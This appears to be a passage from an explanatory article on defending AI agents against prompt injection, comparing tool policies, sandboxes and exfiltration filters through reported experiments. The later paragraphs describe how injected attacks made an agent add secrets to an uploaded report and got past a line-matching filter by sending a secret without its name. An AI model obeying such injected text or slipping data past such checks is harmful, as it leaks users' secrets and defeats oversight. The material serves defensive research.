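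A policy can at least be reused, because it belongs to a tool and applies to every task that uses that tool. Detailed policies also let the agent do more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under a policy that refused important actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, and 62.5% under one that checked where each argument came from. Both policies kept attack success below 1%.

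No policy can check whether free text is true. A stranger who controls part of a change can still influence its description, and a reviewer who trusts the description may approve the change. Labels help if the next reader is another agent that uses them, because CXI treats the description as untrusted again when it reaches another tool. GitHub doesn't keep the label, so people there see only the text.

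### Agents that write and run code

A coding agent has to run code that depends on what it has read. To fix a failing test, it reads the error message, edits the program and runs the test again. CaMeL would treat everything written after reading the error as untrusted, so a policy against running untrusted code would stop the agent from rerunning the test.

Developers therefore run such agents in a sandbox, which limits the damage but doesn't distinguish quoted commands from commands meant to be run. If the build directory is writable, `make clean` deletes the build files whether the user requested it or it came from quoted text, but it can't delete files outside the sandbox.

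Singh and Srinivasa measured how much this protection limits an agent that also has to communicate. Their sandbox blocked the network and made protected files read-only. They observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required it to upload a report. When they let a program outside the sandbox send requests to an approved address, the uploads worked again. Attacks that added a secret to the report also succeeded, because the program checked only the request's destination.

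Next, they refused any request that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. All the harmless tasks succeeded, but two attacks got through by sending a secret value without the name in front of it. A stricter rule required the text to match an approved report exactly. In a separate test, this rule stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. Allowing for formatting differences fixed this in a final test of only four runs. All these tests were small and used one model.

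The strict rule was possible because the text of a status report is known in advance. New code has no approved version to compare it with, so developers who let a coding agent publish its work need another check, such as human review, before the code leaves the sandbox.
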